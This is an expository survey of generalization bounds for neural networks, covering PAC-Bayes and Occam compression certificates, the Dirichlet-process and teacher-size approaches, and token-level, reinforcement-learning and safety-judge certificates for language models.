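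PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every posterior at once, so using the smaller value requires no new theorem. One can rescale the posterior, including its noise, after training and choose the scaling factors that minimize the KL divergence. The rescaled posterior makes the same predictions with the same probabilities, so its bound also applies to the original.

In principle, one could apply the theorem to distributions over functions instead of weights, because the loss depends only on the function. The KL divergence between the distributions over functions is never larger than the one between the distributions over weights. Dziugaite and Roy considered this for another symmetry, the order of the units in a hidden layer, and concluded that the computation is intractable. They also showed that accounting for a finite set of symmetries reduces the KL divergence by at most the logarithm of their number.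 For 600 hidden units there are $600!$ orderings, so the reduction is at most about 3,240 nats. A prior centred at zero would add 118,000 nats at the starting variance, which helps to explain why centring the prior at the initial weights was the better choice. The logarithmic limit does not apply to rescaling, because the scaling factor can take infinitely many values.

### A prior over data instead of weights

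*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) tries to remove weights from the calculation altogether. Its prior is a *Dirichlet process*, a probability distribution over data distributions, spread around a fixed base distribution. After $n$ examples, the posterior concentrates on mixtures of the base distribution and the observed sample. Drawing a data distribution from this posterior and training a network on it gives a random network. The theorem concerns the population risk averaged over such networks, not the risk of a single network trained in the usual way. It assumes i.i.d. examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a deterministic learning algorithm that is a measurable function of the data distribution.

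Training cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions of data, so the divergence over weights is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. Vashishtha computes the divergence between the processes by dividing the space of examples into cells and counting the training examples in each. On MNIST with 256 cells, the reported error bounds range from 8.78% to 10.27% for five networks with 100,000 to 4.2 million parameters. Test errors are 0.8% to 1.0% for the three convolutional networks, and 2.3% and 2.6% for the other two. For a linear classifier, the bound is 16.08% and the test error is 7.65%.

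These limits are not valid certificates. All six equal the training error plus 8.70 percentage points, because the margin depends only on the cell counts. As with Than and Phan's bound, a network that had memorized its training labels would get a limit below 10%, even if the labels were random and its true error was about 90%.

The mistake is replacing the full divergence with the divergence over cells. Grouping examples into cells discards information, which can only reduce the divergence, but the proof requires a quantity at least as large as the divergence over weights. With a single cell, the divergence over cells is zero whatever the network has learned. The full divergence can't be used either, because it is infinite when the base distribution is continuous. The posterior gives positive probability to the exact training images, and the prior gives them none.

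## Why does a short description of a model guarantee generalization?

The Gaussian priors of the last section penalize a network for how far its weights move and how precise they have to be. Another kind of prior penalizes the number of bits needed to write the model down. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ strings have at most $k$ bits, so few models can have a short description, and it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck. Suppose 1,000 examples have coin-flip labels. Any given model matches all of them with probability $2^{-1000}$, and fewer than $2^{101}$ models have descriptions of 100 bits or less. The chance that at least one of these models matches every label is therefore below $2^{-899}$.

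### The Occam bound

Before seeing the sample, choose a decoder, a program that turns strings of bits into models. The *description length* $\ell(h)$ is the number of bits in the string from which the decoder produces $h$. Suppose also that no model's string is the beginning of another's, so that the decoder can always tell where a description ends. Then

$$\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)}\le1.$$

This is Kraft's inequality, and it can be proved with coin flips. An endless sequence of fair coin flips starts with the string for $h$ with probability $2^{-\ell(h)}$. It cannot start with the strings for two different models, because one string would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

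We can therefore give each model a share $\delta\,2^{-\ell(h)}$ of the failure probability. Hoeffding's inequality for each model and a union bound over all of them give the *Occam bound*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ that has a description,

$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Any decoder works, but it must be chosen independently of the sample. Otherwise someone could train a network with a million weights and then write a decoder that outputs that network from the single bit "1". One can use the sample to choose among 1,024 decoders fixed in advance if the description includes the 10 bits that identify the chosen one.

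PAC-Bayes gives nearly the same result. Take the prior $P(h)=2^{-\ell(h)}/Z$, where $Z\le1$ is the sum in Kraft's inequality, and a posterior $Q$ that puts all its weight on one model. The KL divergence is then $\ln(1/P(h))\le\ell(h)\ln2$. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, use a version for codes that do not mark where a description ends. It needs a probability distribution $m$ over lengths, fixed in advance:

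$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\ell(h)\ln2-\ln m(\ell(h)).$$

They suggest giving all lengths up to $2^{72}$ bits the same probability, which adds 72 bits to every description. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, favour shorter lengths and get

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\ell(h)\ln2+2\ln\ell(h),$$

which adds only about 21 bits to a description of 1,700. (Strictly, the weights need another half a nat to sum to at most 1.)

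### How many bits are available?

Take $n=60{,}000$, 95% confidence and a gap of at most 0.1. The Occam bound then requires

$$\ell(h)\ln2+3.0\le2\times60{,}000\times0.1^2=1{,}200,$$

so the description can have at most 1,727 bits, or 216 bytes. The union bound for a finite class gave the same budget, but there every model in the class had to fit within it. Here the class can contain networks of any size, and only the one that training returns has to be short.

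The budget is larger for a model with few training errors. If the model makes none, the binary-KL form of the bound guarantees a true error of at most $1-e^{-c}$, where $c=(\ell(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. This bound is at most 0.1 if the description is no longer than about 9,100 bits.

### The shortest possible description

Which decoder gives the shortest descriptions? A natural candidate is a general-purpose computer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(h)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $h$, written so that the computer can tell where the program ends. The *Solomonoff prior*, after Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964, is

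$$P(h)=\frac{2^{-K(h)}}{Z},\qquad Z\le1.$$

The shortest program that outputs a model $h$, whose length is $K(h)$, is almost as good as a description in any other code. A program can consist of another code's decoder followed by a description in that code, so $K(h)$ exceeds the description's length by at most the length of the decoder. But the decoder could easily be longer than 1,700 bits. Lotfi and colleagues avoid counting its length by treating the decoder as given, which is valid as long as it is the same for every model.

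No program can compute $K$ for every input. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute $K$ for each, and output the first string whose $K$ exceeds a million bits. That program might be 10,000 bits long, but it would output a string that no program shorter than a million bits can output, which is a contradiction. Running all the shorter programs does not help, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

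The bound is still usable because it needs only an upper limit on $K(h)$, and any program that outputs $h$ provides one. Overestimating the complexity makes the certificate looser but not false. One can even leave out $K$, since every decoder fixed in advance satisfies Kraft's inequality. Which models count as simple therefore depends on the decoder, and the theorem does not imply that simple models tend to fit real data. If no model with a short description fits the data, the certificate will be poor.

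### Fitting a network into a few thousand bits

Zhou and colleagues started with pruning, which sets most of the weights to zero. For LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, they kept 1.5% of the weights and stored each as a 4-bit reference to a short list of values. These references take up about 3.2 KiB, but the compressed network took up 8.1 KiB, largely because the description must also record which weights remain.

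They then added noise to the remaining weights, which reduced the effective size to 6.23 kilobytes through a saving known as "bits back". If $2^{20}$ networks have descriptions of $\ell$ bits each and all work equally well, a posterior spread evenly over them has a KL divergence of at most $(\ell-20)\ln2$, because 20 bits of each description only specify which of these networks was chosen.

Lotfi and colleagues avoid having to record positions. They write the network's $D$ weights as

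$$\theta=\theta_0+A\,w,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $w$ is a vector of only $d$ numbers. Training adjusts $w$ and nothing else. The decoder can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $A$ from a random seed, so the description only has to contain $w$.

A random subspace with so few dimensions can contain a good network because large networks have many solutions. If the solutions only have to satisfy $k$ constraints and can otherwise vary freely, a random subspace typically contains one once its dimension $d$ reaches about $k$, just as a random line in three-dimensional space typically crosses a given plane.

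The next step is quantization, which rounds each entry of $w$ to one of $L$ levels. Training continues during this step and adjusts the levels as well as $w$. Arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones, and needs about $H(p)$ bits per entry, where $H(p)=-\sum_kp_k\log_2p_k$ is the entropy of the levels' frequencies $p_k$. The total is

$$\ell(w)\le\lceil d\,H(p)\rceil+L\,(16+\lceil\log_2d\rceil)+2,$$

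where the middle term covers the levels themselves, at 16 bits each, and their frequencies. For MNIST, the best certificate came from $d=1000$ and $L=7$. The entropy of seven levels is at most 2.81 bits, so the formula gives at most 2,992 bits. Lotfi and colleagues report 0.38 kilobytes for LeNet-5, about 3,100 bits, which includes the cost of choosing $d$, $L$ and other settings after seeing the data. Eight combinations, for example, cost 3 bits. At 32 bits per weight, the same network would take nearly 14 million.

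### The certificates

The next table gives certificates in percent at 95% confidence. Results in the pruning column use the quantization and coding of Lotfi and colleagues, but with pruning instead of the random subspace. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Dataset | Classes | Zhou and colleagues | Pruning | Random subspace | Size in kilobytes (subspace) | Subspace, pretrained elsewhere |
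| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 46 | 47.9 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 91.6 | 54.9 | 32.8 | 0.8 | 28.2 |
| SVHN | 10 | – | 74.4 | 36.1 | 1.3 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 58.2 | 1.2 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 4.1 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 96.5 | – | 93.5 | 46.3 | – |

Zhou and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bound on test error at ImageNet scale, 96.5%. They pruned two-thirds of MobileNet, a small network, which left an effective size of 350 kilobytes and a training error of 35%. That size is about 1.6 nats per training image, for which the square-root bound would give more than 120%. They used Catoni's bound, which never exceeds 100%. Lotfi and colleagues reduced the size to 46.3 kilobytes, but the bound improved by only about three points (their tables give 93.5%, their text 94.1%).

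The last column uses a network pretrained on another dataset in place of the random starting point $\theta_0$. This is valid if that dataset is independent of the sample. The description then covers only the change made by fine-tuning, so the certificate does not account for what the network learned in pretraining. Certificates for fine-tuned language models can use the same method.

Lotfi and colleagues also pretrained on part of the *same* dataset and computed the bound on the rest. The bounds fell to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, but the best bound on all six datasets came from $d=0$, which means no further training. These are held-out bounds, which confirms the last section's objection to data-trained priors.

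Like VC bounds, the compression certificates get worse as networks grow past a certain size, even though larger networks usually have lower test errors. When Lotfi and colleagues widened a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its compressed size grew slowly but steadily, and the best certificate came from a network with slightly more parameters than training examples. A better compression method might give larger networks better certificates, but nobody had shown this by the time of their paper.

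### Structured and scrambled data

Without pretraining, the decoder contains no information about the dataset, so the description length should grow when the data have less structure. Lotfi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, and a fully connected network, each with 500,000 parameters. On normal photographs, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better certificate. Shuffling the pixels made it much less compressible, and its certificate became worse than that of the fully connected network, which shuffling did not affect because it had never used the arrangement of the pixels.

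With shuffled labels, every certificate was 100%. Small subspaces could not fit the labels, and larger ones needed descriptions longer than the labels themselves.

No compression method could have done much better on the shuffled labels. If a network gets every label right, anyone who has the images can recover the labels from the network's description, so the description is a compressed version of the labels. But random labels are almost always incompressible, because there are far fewer short strings than possible labelings. A network that has memorized random labels for CIFAR-10 therefore needs a description about as long as the labels themselves, which is 20.3 kilobytes, or $\ln10$ nats per image. Its certificate is then at least

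$$1-e^{-\ln10}=0.90,$$

which is exactly the error of guessing. For the true labels, the best network and the corrections for its mistakes together took 8.6 kilobytes.

Mild compression does not distinguish networks fitted to true labels from networks fitted to random ones. Zhou and colleagues pruned 56-layer networks that had fitted CIFAR-10 with various fractions of random labels. Removing half the weights caused almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Only with heavier pruning did the networks with more random labels lose accuracy sooner.

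Lotfi and colleagues also used the certificates to test whether generalization requires the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples. Training on the full dataset at every step changed the certified error from 11.6% to 11.2% on MNIST, and from 74.7% to 75.3% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the smaller network with the best CIFAR-10 certificate, the certified error rose more, from 58.2% to 61.4%. The noise may therefore help, but certificates of this kind do not depend on it.

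### Is the certified model the one people use?

One objection is that these certificates apply to the compressed network, while people deploy the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the compressed network is much less accurate. A certificate of 58.2% with a description of 1.2 kilobytes implies a training error of about 32%, whereas the ordinary ResNet18 that Bazinet and colleagues trained has a test error of 5.84%. On MNIST, the compressed network's implied training error is about 4%.

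The objection is weaker for the ImageNet result of Zhou and colleagues, because engineers do put pruned and quantized networks on phones. The published compressed version of SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, takes up 0.47 megabytes and gets a certificate of 98.6% without any changes. But light compression that preserves accuracy leaves descriptions too long for a useful certificate, and heavier compression produces a worse model.

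A compressed network's error bound can extend to the original network if we can also bound how often the two disagree on new inputs. Bazinet and colleagues bounded the error of unmodified networks this way, at 3.45% on MNIST and 35.06% on CIFAR-10. However, their compressed networks had already trained on 20% and 50% of the training set, and the descriptions covered only later changes, which took a few hundred bits.

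A long description is also no evidence of poor generalization. Adding tiny random amounts to the weights of a compressed network makes them nearly incompressible but hardly changes its predictions. Lotfi and colleagues therefore claim that compressibility implies generalization, but not the reverse.

### Data that a small network could have labelled

Can a theorem cover networks that nobody has compressed? Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, start from an idealized form of training: draw networks from a prior until one fits every training example, and keep it. Suppose the networks with a population risk of zero have a total prior probability $p$. They fit every sample, so the networks that fit have a prior probability of at least $p$, and restricting the prior to them multiplies its density by at most $1/p$. A single-draw PAC-Bayes bound then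 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw,

$$R(h)\le\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The drawn network need not have a short description itself. It is enough that networks with zero risk are common under the prior.

To show that they are common, suppose a small "teacher" network labels the data perfectly and the trained "student" is a larger network of the same depth. Each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability, and each neuron has an additional weight that scales its output. A student computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's weights and the scaling weights of all the others are zero. The remaining weights can then take any of the $Q$ values. Let $m$ be the number of the teacher's parameters plus the number of the student's neurons. Then $p\ge Q^{-m}$, and the bound becomes $(m\ln Q+\ln(1/\delta))/n$.

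Suppose the teacher has 3,000 parameters and the student has 2,000 neurons and a million weights, each with 16 possible values. Then $m=5000$, and a bound of 0.1 needs about 139,000 examples. Counting all the student's weights would raise that to 28 million.

The scaling weights restrict the architecture. Bazinet and colleagues describe the approach as limited to networks with gated activations and residual connections (links that skip layers). In slides on the work, Dziugaite and Roy say that the argument depends on quantized weights, that random drawing may be a poor model of training, and that the bound cannot explain why networks work as their size grows without limit.

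They can do without the perfect teacher by drawing the student from a Gibbs posterior instead. Up to constant factors, the student's risk is then at most

$$R(\text{teacher})+\sqrt{\frac{m\ln Q+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every possible teacher, and nobody has to know which one is best. On MNIST, a teacher with three hidden units and an error of 14.5% would give a bound of 37.4%, provided that its weights could be rounded to 4 bits without loss. Dziugaite and Roy had not tried the rounding, so this is not yet a certificate.

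The result suggests measuring the complexity of a *dataset* by $C(\varepsilon)$, the size of the smallest teacher whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the best possible error is zero, a sharper form of the bound, ignoring $\ln Q$ and the confidence term, is of order $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon\,C(\varepsilon)/n}$. When $C(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-a}$, the two terms are equal at $\varepsilon=n^{-1/(a+1)}$, so the risk falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/(a+1)}$. For $a=9$, ten times as much data reduces the bound by about 21%.

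Dziugaite and Roy also use this relationship in reverse. If the measured error of networks on a benchmark falls more slowly than $n^{-1/(a+1)}$, they take it as evidence that $C(\varepsilon)$ grows faster than $\varepsilon^{-a}$, and so that no family of small teachers fits the data that well. This inference assumes that ordinary training does at least as well as a draw from the Gibbs posterior, which the theorem does not show.

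## What can be certified about language models?

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Three things make the Occam bound from the last section hard to apply. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, has no upper limit. The tokens in a document are not independent examples. And language models have billions of parameters, whereas the image certificates needed models that could be described in a few kilobytes.

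### Putting a ceiling on the loss

If a model gives the actual next token a probability of $2^{-1000}$, its loss on that token is 1,000 bits, which outweighs hundreds of good predictions. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this with *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform guess. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

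$$\tilde p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})=(1-\alpha)\,p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})+\frac{\alpha}{V},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. The distance between the largest and smallest possible loss is

$$\Delta=\log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right),$$

and the margin of the bound is proportional to it.

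GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. With $\alpha=0.5$, the smoothed loss lies between 1.0 and 16.6 bits. With $\alpha=0.01$, smoothing adds almost no loss to good predictions, but the width of the range, $\Delta$, rises from 15.6 to 22.2 bits. The certificate covers only the smoothed model, because the original can still have a very large loss on a rare token.

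For this loss, a bound is "non-vacuous" if it is below the loss of a uniform guess. This is a weak standard, because a model that used only each token's overall frequency, and not the context, would also meet it.

### Whole documents as examples

The simplest way to handle the dependence between tokens is to treat each document as one example, because documents drawn at random from a large collection can be independent even though the tokens inside them are not. The loss on a document is its average loss per token, and the margin is $\Delta$ times the Occam bound's margin, with the number of documents as the sample size.

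Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to get the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. To make the descriptions short enough, they combined the random subspaces of the last section with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a product of rank 4, $A$ and $B$ together have 6,144 entries, compared with 589,824 in $W_0$. SubLoRA then restricts these entries to a random subspace, so the description only has to specify a much shorter vector $w$. In pretraining, $W_0$ holds random numbers, so the description of $w$ has to contain everything the model learned from the text.

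Evaluating a model on millions of documents is slow, so Lotfi and colleagues also extended the bound so that it can be computed from a random subsample of them. This step needs no union bound over models, because the model is fixed before the subsample is drawn. With 10,000 documents and $\Delta=15.6$, subsampling adds only about 0.2 bits to the bound.

The bounds are non-vacuous for models with up to nearly a billion parameters. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, whereas the image certificates got worse as networks grew. But Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) note in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models write poor text and that the document-level bounds become vacuous for models with billions of parameters.

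### Tokens as data points

A collection of 10 million documents might contain 10 billion tokens. If each token, rather than each document, counted as a data point, the margin would shrink by a factor of about 30. The 2024 paper uses *martingales*, a mathematical model of fair games, to count tokens this way.

Fix a model $h$ and let $b_t$ be its smoothed loss on token $t$. Let $\bar b_t$ be the average of that loss over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by how likely they really were given the preceding text. The difference $\bar b_t-b_t$ has an average of zero whatever came before, like the winnings in one round of a fair game. Hoeffding's lemma therefore applies to each round in turn, and after $m$ tokens

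$$\mathbb E\left[e^{\lambda\sum_t(\bar b_t-b_t)}\right]\le e^{m\lambda^2\Delta^2/8}.$$

Independent examples would satisfy the same inequality. The rest of the Occam argument goes through unchanged, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model $h$ with a description of $\ell(h)$ bits,

$$\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\bar b_t\ \le\ \frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m b_t+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

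The left-hand side averages the loss over contexts already in the training text, with a fresh draw of the next token for each, so it is not the loss on new documents. If the corpus contains the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove", the bound covers other ways that "She put the kettle on the" might have continued, but not sentences that begin differently.

A model that predicts well in every context from its training corpus and guesses uniformly in all others would have just as low a left-hand side, though it would be useless on new text. Such a model is unlikely because a short description leaves little room for a list of training contexts, but the theorem does not rule it out. Repeated passages also weaken the guarantee. When a passage has already appeared in the corpus, the preceding text includes the earlier copy, so a "fresh" next token will often be the same one again.

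The weaker guarantee requires far less compression of the model. With a margin of 2 bits per token and $\Delta=15.6$, ten million documents allow a description of about 59 kilobytes, while 10 billion tokens allow 59 megabytes. For a network of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, 59 megabytes is 3.8 bits per parameter, which ordinary quantization can achieve.

Lotfi and colleagues could therefore use milder methods in 2024. One is to build large matrices out of small ones. The *Kronecker product* of two 64 × 64 matrices is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that takes 8,192 numbers to describe instead of 16.8 million. *Monarch matrices*, which are products of block-diagonal matrices with their entries rearranged, are less restrictive but need more numbers. Another is to quantize a finished model without further training. With these methods they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models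 as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta that was in practical use.

A rough calculation shows why this is feasible. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bits each, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a training set of 2 trillion tokens. With $\alpha=0.5$, the margin is 2.3 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15.0 bits per token for a uniform guess. If the same text were divided into 2 billion documents, the document-level margin would be 74 bits.

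### Why larger models can have smaller gaps

Developers usually train larger models on more text. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws put the best use of a fixed computing budget at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the size of the model. If each parameter takes $b$ bits to describe, the complexity per token is then

$$C=\frac{b\ln2}{20}$$

and the margin is $\Delta\sqrt{C/2}$. The number of parameters has cancelled out, so on this account a larger model does no better and no worse than a small one.

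Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, argue that larger models do better for two reasons. First, the losses of a good model vary much less than their full range $\Delta$ allows. Freedman's inequality, a martingale result, takes advantage of this. In its simplest form, where the variance $v$ of the losses is known, the margin is

$$\sqrt{2vC}+\frac{\Delta C}{3}.$$

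Finzi and colleagues prove a version that uses only measured quantities. For $b=2$, $\Delta=15$ and a standard deviation of 3 bits, the simple form gives a margin of 1.5 bits, compared with 2.8 bits from Hoeffding. Both the variance and the margin fall as models grow.

The second reason is that rounding the weights degrades larger models less, so $b$ can be smaller. Finzi and colleagues explain this with an information-theoretic argument that, along the compute-optimal path, the rate at which a model can take in new information grows more slowly than its capacity. A larger model therefore has more unused capacity per parameter. If $b$ fell to 1 and the standard deviation to 2.5 bits, the margin above would drop to 0.8 bits.

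The scaling law concerns the gap between training loss and expected loss. A larger model can also have a lower expected loss because its training loss is lower. As with any martingale bound of this kind, the expectation is over new tokens in contexts from the training data.

### Certifying only the update

Most people who train a language model start from an existing one. As with the pretrained image networks of the last section, the description then needs to contain only the change, which makes much tighter certificates possible. A model with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 64 billion bits, whereas one of the updates described below takes 7,726. Because a certificate for the updated model takes the original model as given, it guarantees performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task but doesn't explain why pretraining produced a model that needed such a small change.

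*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) applies this idea to a common way of improving a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks each one (by running code against tests, for example), and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The bound is a *lower* limit on the average reward on new prompts.

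The answers are random, because the model draws each token according to its probabilities, and the distribution of answers changes with the model. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each position $t$ and each token $v$, draw a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $\xi_t(v)=-\ln(-\ln U)$. If $s_t(v)$ is the model's score for the token and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, choose

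$$y_t=\arg\max_v\left(\frac{s_t(v)}{\tau}+\xi_t(v)\right).$$

This selects each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. Once the noise is fixed, the answer is a deterministic function of the prompt and the model, so a union bound over models works as before.

Suppose there are $m$ independent training prompts with $n$ answers each, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write $\rho(h)$ for the expected reward on a new prompt and $\hat\rho(h)$ for the measured average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every update $h$,

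$$\rho(h)\ge\hat\rho(h)-\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln2+2\ln\ell(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

In the first bracket, the 1 accounts for the limited number of prompts, and the $1/\sqrt n$ accounts for the limited number of answers to each prompt.

### A strong teacher and a tiny student

The theorem doesn't restrict how training finds the update, so Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update, which is far too long to certify. They then use the teacher to train a student with a tiny update. The student generates its own answers and the teacher scores every token, which gives much more feedback than a single reward at the end of each answer.

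The student uses TinyLoRA, a method that changes a weight matrix by

$$W=W_0+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^u v_iP_i\right)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the main directions of $W_0$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. The decoder can reproduce all of these, so the description only has to include the $u$ numbers $v_i$ for each matrix. With $u=16$ and 249 matrices in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, there are 3,984 numbers. Rounding each to one of five levels and using an efficient code gives 7,642 bits for the mathematics student. Specifying the levels and how many there are adds 84 bits, for a total of 7,726.

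The training set contains 456,285 mathematics problems. With 64 answers per problem, the theorem's penalty at 95% confidence is 8.6 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on only 4,096 randomly chosen problems, which adds 2.2 points, so the certified accuracy is about 10.9 points below the measured accuracy. The same calculation gives a gap of 6.0 points for turning questions into database queries, which has 2.5 million prompts. The gaps for programming and general knowledge lie in between, which matches the published range of 6 to 11 points.

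The students keep 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their certified accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy. Some of that improvement may come from learning the required answer format, since the checker rejects correct answers it cannot parse. Training TinyLoRA by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

Two details of the calculation need correcting, though neither makes the results vacuous. Zhu and colleagues chose the number of rounding levels by comparing ten bounds, but their allowance for measuring accuracy on a subsample assumes that the model was chosen without looking at that subsample. Covering all ten choices would increase the allowance by about 0.6 points. They also report a bound of 0.56 on the average reward used in training for database queries, which was measured at 0.64. The reward is 1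 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable one. Its range is therefore 2, which doubles the penalty to 0.12, so the bound should be about 0.52.

The independence assumption matters more. The 2.5 million database questions concern only 16,583 databases. If new questions come from the same databases, counting each question as a separate example is reasonable. For a guarantee about new databases, each database would have to count as one example, much as each document did in the first language-model bounds, and the penalty would be nearly 50 points.

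### Safety judges

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's output for harmful content. In November 2026, Lamb and colleagues certified five of these models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families. They fine-tuned each model on four public benchmarks, which have between 792 and 300,567 training examples each, and computed the certificates from those training examples.

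With only 792 examples, every bit of the description counts. Lamb and colleagues start from a version of TinyLoRA in which all the matrices in a layer share the same trained numbers. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers. With one number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, the update itself takes

$$32\times1\times2=64\text{ bits}.$$

The decoder also needs the scale of the rounded numbers. Storing a 16-bit scale for every layer takes another $32\times16=512$ bits, for a total of 576. The LoRA-GT method uses a single scale for the whole network, which reduces the total to $64+16=80$ bits.

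Marking the length of the description brings the totals to 592 bits with separate scales and 91 bits with a shared one. If the judge makes errors on 15% of the 792 examples, the certificate is 65% with separate scales, which is worse than a coin flip, and 34% with a shared scale. The published certificates also include a few bits for the random seed and the choice of settings. With 300,567 examples, the same reduction in bits would improve the certificate by only about one point.

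The largest benchmark, BeaverTails, consists of answers by the model Alpaca-7B that people labelled safe or unsafe. The table gives error rates in percent after quantization, with certificates at 95% confidence.

| Judge | Standard LoRA: test error | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA-GT: certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14.6 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 14.6 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
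| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.1 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.0 | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 14.1 | 16.2 | 16.9 |

Standard LoRA has the lowest test error for every judge, but all its certificates are vacuous. Its updates take at least 800,000 bits, or nearly 2 nats per example even on this benchmark, so a judge with no training errors would still have an error bound of about 84%. The compact updates have certificates within two points of their test errors, but those test errors are 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with standard LoRA, mostly because the updates have so few trainable parameters and only slightly because of rounding.

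The other benchmarks have fewer examples and looser certificates: 17.8% to 32.2% on Aegis (28,984 examples), 25.8% to 30.5% on OpenAI Moderation (1,344) and 36.0% to 39.5% on Egida (792). All are below the 50% error of a coin flip, but on a benchmark where most examples have the same label, a judge that always gave that label would also be below 50%.

Lamb and colleagues also certify the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the true label. Certifying it is useful when an operator blocks answers above a set probability of harm, because a judge can classify well and still output misleading probabilities. On BeaverTails the certified scores range from 0.129 to 0.160, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

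Shorter descriptions do not always give better certificates. On average, 2-bit rounding worked best on the two smallest benchmarks and 4-bit rounding on the two larger ones, where the extra errors from coarser rounding outweighed the benefit of a shorter description. The judge's size had less influence than the length of the update, as expected when the judge's original weights add nothing to the description length.

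Each guarantee covers one combination of prompts, answering model and settings, so the BeaverTails certificates do not cover answers from another model. Each guarantee also requires the judge's original weights to be independent of the benchmark. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap between the benchmarks and the judges' training data, but the benchmarks are public, so the training data could include them.

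### Prompts

Some users cannot change a model's weights and can adapt it only by rewording the prompt. A prompt is already a short description, and a language model can supply the prior because it gives natural phrases a higher probability than odd ones. The KL divergence for a single prompt is then $-\ln P(\text{prompt})$. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 for tasks with thousands of examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to extend it to tasks with a few hundred.

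The main idea is to condition the prior on a description of the task. The prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a negative log-probability of 39.6 nats under a prior that starts from an empty text. If the prior starts instead from a sentence explaining that the prompt is for hate speech detection, this falls to 26.9 nats. Someone can write that sentence without looking at the examples, so the prior remains valid.

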